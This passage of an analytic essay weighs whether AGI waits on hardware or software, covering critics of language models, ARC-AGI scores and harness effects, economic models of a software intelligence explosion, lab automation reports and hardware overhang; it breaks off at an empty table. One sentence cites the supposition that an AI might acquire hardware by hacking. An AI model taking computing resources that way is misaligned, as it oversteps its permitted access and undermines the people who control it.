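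But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Much of what a child sees is repetition, while writers have already condensed what they know into text. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of that visual data, and they still learn to speak and reason. A four-year-old has also heard only tens of millions of words, so the model was trained on several hundred thousand times as much language. People learn language from far less text or speech than current models need, and LeCun's comparison does not explain how. Video alone has not closed the gap either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it learned much less.

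### Learning more from less experience

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. Developers also choose practice tasks with benchmarks in mind, so high scores can exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. He described a model that introduces a second programming error while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

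Sutskever expects wider use of value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends. In the simplest kind of reasoning training, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. With a value function, it could learn from a bad decision as soon as the estimate fell. Sutskever thinks this would make training more efficient, but that the same results could be reached more slowly without it. Value functions are therefore not the missing principle he has in mind, which he declined to describe.

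Sutskever's evidence that such a principle exists is that people learn so well. Evolution could explain some of this. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. But the teenager starts with excellent inherited vision. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement but finds it much less convincing for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. People's ability to learn these subjects is a good reason to think they have a better general learning method than current AI. It doesn't show that the method would need little computation, and Sutskever told Patel that neurons might do more computation than people think.

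He also predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by then but had not described any results, so outsiders had no system they could use to test his idea.

### Learning that does not stop

Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters once training ends. The model can use notes and earlier messages, but only while they remain in its input. Sutton, who now runs Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, wants systems that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders argued that the world is far more complex than any mind or simulator, so everything a system learns is an approximation that needs constant updating. For this reason, they called synthetic data "a big mistake". In Sutton's opinion,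 language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence.

If the training process is simply left running, a network may forget old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied this second problem in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Their method, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones, and networks trained this way kept learning.

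Sutton told Sequoia Capital that related ideas could completely cure forgetting too. The *Nature* experiment is weaker evidence for that, because a network can stay good at learning new tasks while losing its old ones. Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would today need 13 H100 chips to store it, which draw about 9 kilowatts at full load. Oak Lab would therefore need much more efficient hardware as well as a new algorithm.

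### Rules that hold everywhere

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols. In an ordinary program, a rule such as "add x and y" works for any two numbers. A network that learns addition from examples may work only for numbers like those it has seen. In an early experiment, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested the networks on odd numbers, their answers still ended in 0, although most people would have guessed that the rule was to copy every digit. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

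Many language models can now write and run code, which Marcus counts as evidence for his view. This has some merit, because a computer running that code does apply rules exactly. But if any use of a symbolic tool supports his view, the view becomes hard to disprove and no longer implies that developers must replace language models.

### A method the brain already uses

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the most radical claim. He expects superintelligence to come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. His evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm across about 100 million repeating units. People developed farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, although it evolved for none of them. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of each unit do, but their simulations are still toy models.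 Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let engineers write a program that could do everything the cortex does.

Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm and make up for it with huge amounts of compute and human work. With the right algorithm, he guesses, human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what is needed. An RTX 4090, one such card, does about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed, which is 200,000 times less than Grok 4's training took. It would need about four years to match the lowest estimate given earlier for the brain's computation over thirty years. Its memory is 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less than Moravec allowed for the brain's synapses. Byrnes's guess therefore depends on either a low estimate of the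 brain's computation or an algorithm more efficient than the brain's.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm if it existed. Byrnes admits that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, and notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. These examples show that a search can take a long time, but they give no reason to expect it to end soon. Byrnes suggests 5 to 25 years and adds that nobody really knows. His view is almost purely the timing version of the software-bottleneck claim, since the hardware he describes is already in people's homes.

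### What would prove the critics wrong

Byrnes gives a concrete example of something he thinks language models will never do. The other tests in this table follow from what each critic believes is missing.

| Critic | Missing ability | Result that would count against the critic |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting the results of actions | A model trained mainly to predict tokens plans in unfamiliar physical surroundings as well as people do |
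| Sutskever | Generalising from little experience | A larger model of the current kind learns a new profession from as much experience as a human trainee gets |
| Sutton | Learning throughout its life | A model with frozen parameters does a changing job for years as well as a person who keeps learning |
| Marcus | Applying rules to any input | A network without code tools reliably applies a new rule to inputs far outside its training |
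| Byrnes | Carrying out large projects alone | Language models found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help |

Nobody has published a result that clearly passes any of these tests. The closest large body of evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to new tasks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the ARC Prize Foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

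### Adapting to new puzzles

In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Official scores come from hidden tasks, to make it harder for developers to train on the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. At least two untrained members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but only two to ten people tried each one, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

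OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark using a great deal of compute, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*. ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version that March to find gaps in ability that do not close through "scaling up". Language models without reasoning training scored 0% on it, and reasoning systems scored below 10%.

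The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% at launch, which later rescoring raised to about 0.5%. The table below shows how leading models have done since May 2025.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |
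| March 2026 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | 95% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 95% comes from OpenAI's own table, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) independently confirms a score above 90%. Within about fourteen months, models therefore closed most of a gap that the designers had chosen because scaling did not seem to close it.

Scores on the third version are harder to interpret because they depend on how many actions a player takes as well as whether it wins. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

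Practice may explain part of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained its model's improvement, and describes targeted training as a plausible cause. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar games, which would make it like Sutskever's first student.

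### The same model with a different harness

A harness is the program that connects a model to its task. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model a text version of the screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

That last job had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In July 2026 OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working the game out again. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

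In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on the hidden games. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning and summarises long histories. "Reasoning effort" in this table sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

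| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The model's parameters were the same in every run, so the difference between the harnesses comes from software. More computation cannot explain it, because the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

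The adapter mostly let Astra work the way OpenAI had trained it to, rather than giving it a new ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare developers. It also thinks a future general intelligence should manage without special help. Both harnesses are reasonable tests, but comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, as many people did, is misleading because both the model and the harness had changed.

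Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, also reached almost 100% with the company's own harness. If independent testers confirm this on hidden games, a model from July already had most of the ability it needed and lacked only a better harness.

### What the games suggest about each critic

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are fairly strong evidence that language models can build useful world models. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behaved and used that knowledge to plan. LeCun could point out that the games take place on small grids with fixed rules, so they don't test whether a model can deal with the noisy images and slipping objects that a robot faces.

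Astra's notes are also relevant to Marcus's argument. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording positions, lengths and planned moves almost like lines of code. The harness had no separate symbolic system, so a neural network can evidently produce and use symbols on its own. The notes don't show whether it would use them reliably in much larger problems.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, which is the finding most relevant to Sutskever's argument. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The result shows that Astra learns a new game from very little experience. But its earlier training was far larger than any person's education, and learning a small game is much easier than learning a profession.

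Astra's parameters do not change as it plays, so its results are little evidence for or against Sutton's claim. But the harness experiments do show that remembering recent experience is extremely valuable, and that a model can do some of that remembering with notes and summaries, without updating its parameters.

The difference in cost between Astra and human testers is consistent with Byrnes's view that far more efficient algorithms exist, although prices include much besides computation. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, which is at least $190 a game if the hidden set had no more than 100 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, and estimated that their brains used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity.

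### Additions and replacements

Defenders of language models can reply that developers keep adding the missing abilities to existing systems without abandoning transformers. Reasoning training helped models with the first grid puzzles, and better memory helped them with the games. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, developers were also raising scores on ARC-AGI-2 with programs that made existing models refine their answers repeatedly.

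Critics reply that each addition was new software. After o3's success, Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, still used the slogan "New ideas still needed", and developers did go on to use new ideas. This supports the view that hardware alone is not enough. It gives much less support to the timing version of the claim, because the additions came within months and premise 2 allows two decades. The case for a long delay requires an ability that developers can get only by replacing the language model, and ARC-AGI has not so far identified one. But its puzzles, like FrontierMath's problems, have checkable answers, so language models could still lack an ability that is harder to score.

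In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes the head of OpenAI as saying in 2026 that he would bet on another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from LSTMs to transformers at about 350-fold for 2023 compute budgets. Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman does not say in the quoted remarks that AGI requires a new architecture. He could consistently believe that current methods are sufficient and that a better architecture would achieve AGI sooner or more cheaply.

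Many researchers share the critics' doubts. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published another survey in March 2025, with 475 respondents, mostly academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the recent gains on ARC-AGI. The second also left unclear whether reasoning training or a better harness counts as a "current approach", so two researchers who expected the same future could have given opposite answers.

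## Whether software progress depends on more hardware

Reasoning training and better memory were new software, but researchers had to find out which versions worked. They usually test an idea by building it into a model and checking whether the results improve, and each test uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect a public product.

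Good software may therefore be lacking partly because researchers don't have enough chips to search for it. If so, cheaper chips would also lead to better software sooner. But AI systems that do research might learn more from each experiment, so software could improve quickly on existing chips.

### How research effort becomes better algorithms

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In AI research, the inputs are labour (thinking, by people or by AI) and compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version:

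improvement per year = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and θ is a constant.
- Research effort combines labour and compute.
- λ is at most 1. If it is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the improvement, because of duplicated work.
- φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is less than 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort.

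Suppose φ is 0 and a team of fixed size adds one unit of quality a year. If quality starts at 1, it grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third.

Most fields of research seem to have diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

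Ideas will probably get harder to find, but AI research has an unusual way to compensate. Once AI systems can do AI research, a more efficient algorithm lets the same hardware run more of these researchers, whereas a better chip does not supply more chip engineers.

### Substitutes and complements

How much those extra researchers would achieve on fixed hardware depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher. The two inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers.

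The table starts with one unit of labour and one of compute, which count equally and together produce one unit of research effort. Compute then stays at one unit while labour grows.

| Labour | Effort at elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Effort at elasticity 1 | Effort at elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Adding AI researchers can at most double the research effort if labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but extra researchers keep helping if the two are substitutes.

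Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If the elasticity is below 1, φ must be greater than 1. A fixed team of human researchers would then already be getting faster every year without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, it is enough for φ and λ to add up to more than 1, which they consider possible.

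### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, and chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise estimated them from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Their only source on research compute was one report about OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

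In their baseline model, which measures research compute in FLOP, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

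A simplified case explains the reversal. Suppose that over some period a company's staff and wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls by a third, and the company quadruples the compute it uses for research and for its largest model.

- **Counted in FLOP**, the price fell 1.5-fold and compute per researcher rose fourfold. The elasticity is ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4.
- **Counted in experiments** that each use 1% as much compute as the largest model, the company ran as many as before. But each one cost 4 / 1.5 = 2.7 times more. The company did not cut back at all when the price rose, so the elasticity is 0.

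The company did the same thing in both calculations, but the calculations make different assumptions about whether an experiment has to grow with the models it is meant to improve. The companies' spending cannot show which assumption is correct.

Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu point out that if FLOP were the right unit, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The companies may also have bought more compute because scaling laws led them to expect better models, rather than because chips were cheaper.

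The experiment-based estimate depends even more on the assumption of one third. If research compute is always in fixed proportion to training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the study contains no real measurements of that input. The OpenAI estimate for 2024 implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, but using that ratio for every year would leave both elasticities unchanged. A ratio that changed over the decade could change them a great deal.

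Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much compute past inventions needed

The transformer is an important invention that came from a small machine, which is evidence that useful experiments do not have to be nearly as large as the leading models. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced it took three and a half days to train on eight chips and used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in less than a day. The inventors must have run other experiments first, but they did not need one of the world's largest computers.

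In the 2025 study *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s at once. This is good evidence that many improvements do not need huge experiments. But among the innovations that used substantial compute, the amount doubled every year, and the list leaves out the compute used on ideas that failed.

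Small experiments also help only if their results hold for larger models. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a small test may understate the value of an invention whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, raises the possibility that each new generation of hardware gave researchers easy improvements to find at a scale nobody had tried before. In that case, the supply of easy improvements would end if hardware stopped growing. Eth and Davidson consider it an open question whether growing hardware made advances such as the transformer possible.

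### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson mainly argue that software could still improve faster and faster without new chips. They imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research, and suppose that hardware stops growing when these systems arrive.

Their toy model begins with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the second doubling is:

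| | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress slows down in the first case and accelerates in the second, where the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits before then, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

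Eth and Davidson summarise this with a returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Even at that rate, if the first doubling took a month, software would become roughly 30 times better within a year.

Eth and Davidson took estimates of r from Epoch AI research, which compared improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers. The central values were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson raised their range to between 1 and 4 because these figures omit improvements such as post-training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute and automated researchers would not.

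That last correction could determine whether progress accelerates or slows down. Suppose software efficiency triples each year while research staff grow 2.3-fold. If staff growth accounts for all of the gain, r is ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3, and progress accelerates. But the world's stock of AI chips has also grown about 3.3-fold a year. If labour and compute contribute equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research effort grew about 2.75-fold a year, the geometric mean of the two, and the return to all research effort is about 1.1. With hardware fixed, only labour's half of the effort can grow, so r drops to about 0.54 and progress slows down.

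Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They allowed for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years into one at about 20%. These figures assume an elasticity of 1. Davidson and Houlden describe the results as heavily influenced by guesswork.

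### The compute objection and Davidson's answers

If the true elasticity is less than 1, there is a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and compute count equally, the limits are:

| Elasticity | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
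|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research is similar, a software-only acceleration would end almost as soon as it started. Progress would reach a maximum speed, then slow as ideas became harder to find.

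Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing are a good guide. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI labour might grow a millionfold. Their estimates also cover the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Researchers with fixed hardware can run smaller experiments or stop failing ones early, which has no close equivalent in a factory with a fixed number of machines. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because businesses reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.

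His most important answer is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment requires. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such models. Both inputs would then grow on fixed hardware. Whether this works again depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is right, because the gain disappears if experiments have to keep up with the largest AI models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

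That is a good point against the strictest version of the objection, but it is less decisive if many algorithmic gains depend on scale. In that case, increasingly large training runs would have raised measured progress and could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters but does not set a rigid limit. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, they expected to progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, it would be 90% slower. But few of them had experienced such a cut, and a moderate cut in compute differs from multiplying labour a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed.

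Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up of less than 30 times rather implausible. That is itself a judgement about what unlimited AI labour could do, so it adds little independent evidence. He also thinks the exact value within this range matters little early on, but by his formula a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32 times if the elasticity is 1 and only 10 times if it is 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

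### When acceleration sustains itself

All these arguments are about what happens after AI takes over the whole research process. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test that people can apply earlier, while human researchers still do much of the work. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. This affects the discovery of new improvements in two ways:

- **Direct feedback.** Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder.
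- **Feedback through capability.** Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with research.

If the two effects together raise the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1%, the growth rate itself rises, and progress keeps accelerating even if human labour and compute stay fixed. As a condition:

direct feedback + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

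In traditional industries the direct feedback is well below 1, so AI has to supply the rest.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. The middle factor then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

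For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported that another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, it is about 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

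So the feedback probably was not strong enough over that period, but this conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and the gains may have come mostly from the newest models. If productivity doubled over the last five points alone, from twice to four times its original level, each of those points added about 15%. The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all improvements to a model. Using that estimate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%.

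Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might soon run out. Suppose training consists of two steps that each take half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on that step would save almost nothing. An experiment by METR suggests that current AI agents exhaust the easy gains quickly, though it was a single run on one kind of problem. An agent tried to speed up the training of nanoGPT. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to paying human researchers declined much more slowly.

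Outside such models, developers would also add hardware, because more capable AI earns them more money, some of which they would spend on chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate feedback loop, which could accelerate progress even if software alone fell short of the threshold.

### Separating efficiency from capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, splits AI's contribution to research into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work each unit of compute produces.

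Tadepalli shows that AI's efficiency and its capability both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

He estimated a return for each part, again with 1 as the threshold. For efficiency, he divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86) and got 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research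 work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is a more reliable result. Excluding the scale-independent estimate from his average would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.3.

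His result is more favourable to acceleration than the one from Cunningham and colleagues, partly because his model leaves out experiments and uses compute only to run AI researchers. He also attributes past progress to the growth in staff, as the first estimates of r did, although compute for experiments was growing too. If that compute caused some of the progress, an efficiency return of 1.07 could easily fall below 1 on fixed hardware.

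### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence comes from companies that already use AI in their research. For its automation index, Anthropic divides its model research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. According to Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Yet Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

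The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Automation would have to remove half the working time to double the pace. The remaining delay could come from tasks that still need people or from waiting for experiments, and the index does not separate the two.

All of this is self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted as automated. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a controlled METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the experiment is better evidence about how reliable self-reports are than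 about how much AI helps now.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so they compete with experiments for the same machines. As AI takes over more of the labour, software research comes to depend on hardware for its labour as well as its experiments.

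## What follows if hardware is ready before the software

AI researchers run on chips, so the effect of the first human-level AI will depend partly on how many chips are available when someone builds it. Shulman and Sandberg argued that this depends on whether hardware or software caused the wait. Sandberg set out their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*, roughly as follows:

1. Extra hardware makes an AI more powerful, because it can run faster, think harder or exist in more copies.
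2. If hardware is the limit, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable machine can handle it. The AI will need nearly all of that machine, so further growth has to wait for new hardware.
3. If software is the limit, chips keep improving after they pass the level a human-level AI needs. When the software finally arrives, its makers can run many copies or faster ones at once. This surplus is called a hardware overhang.
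4. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early and gradual change, and pessimists a late and sudden one.

Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a change both late and smooth. Doubts about software are a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not to expect a smoother transition. The transition would also be hard to foresee, since the decisive idea might come after decades of disappointing results.

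### Twenty years of cheaper chips

Suppose a company can afford the hardware for one human-level mind, but nobody writes the software for another twenty years. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, there are eight doublings in that time, and the same money buys

2⁸ = 256

times as much computing. The company could run 256 copies, or perhaps one copy that does a year's thinking in a day and a half. Extra copies are the safer assumption, because newer chips gain most of their speed by doing more calculations side by side. The result depends heavily on the price trend. Doubling every 2.5 years is growth of about 1.32 times a year, and at 1.5 times a year the company could run about 3,300 copies.

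An AI would probably not be limited to its original hardware budget. Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, expected owners to keep buying hardware for more copies until another copy would earn less than its computing cost. They added that an AI might also get hardware by hacking.

If hardware is the limit, the company starts with one copy. Sandberg expected growth at first to follow Moore's law, but AI compute and software efficiency are both growing faster than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute used to run AI grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Software improvements have also been cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, and Forethought points out that they don't have to wait for chip factories.

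| What grows after the first copy | Growth a year | Years to reach 256 copies |
|---|---|---|
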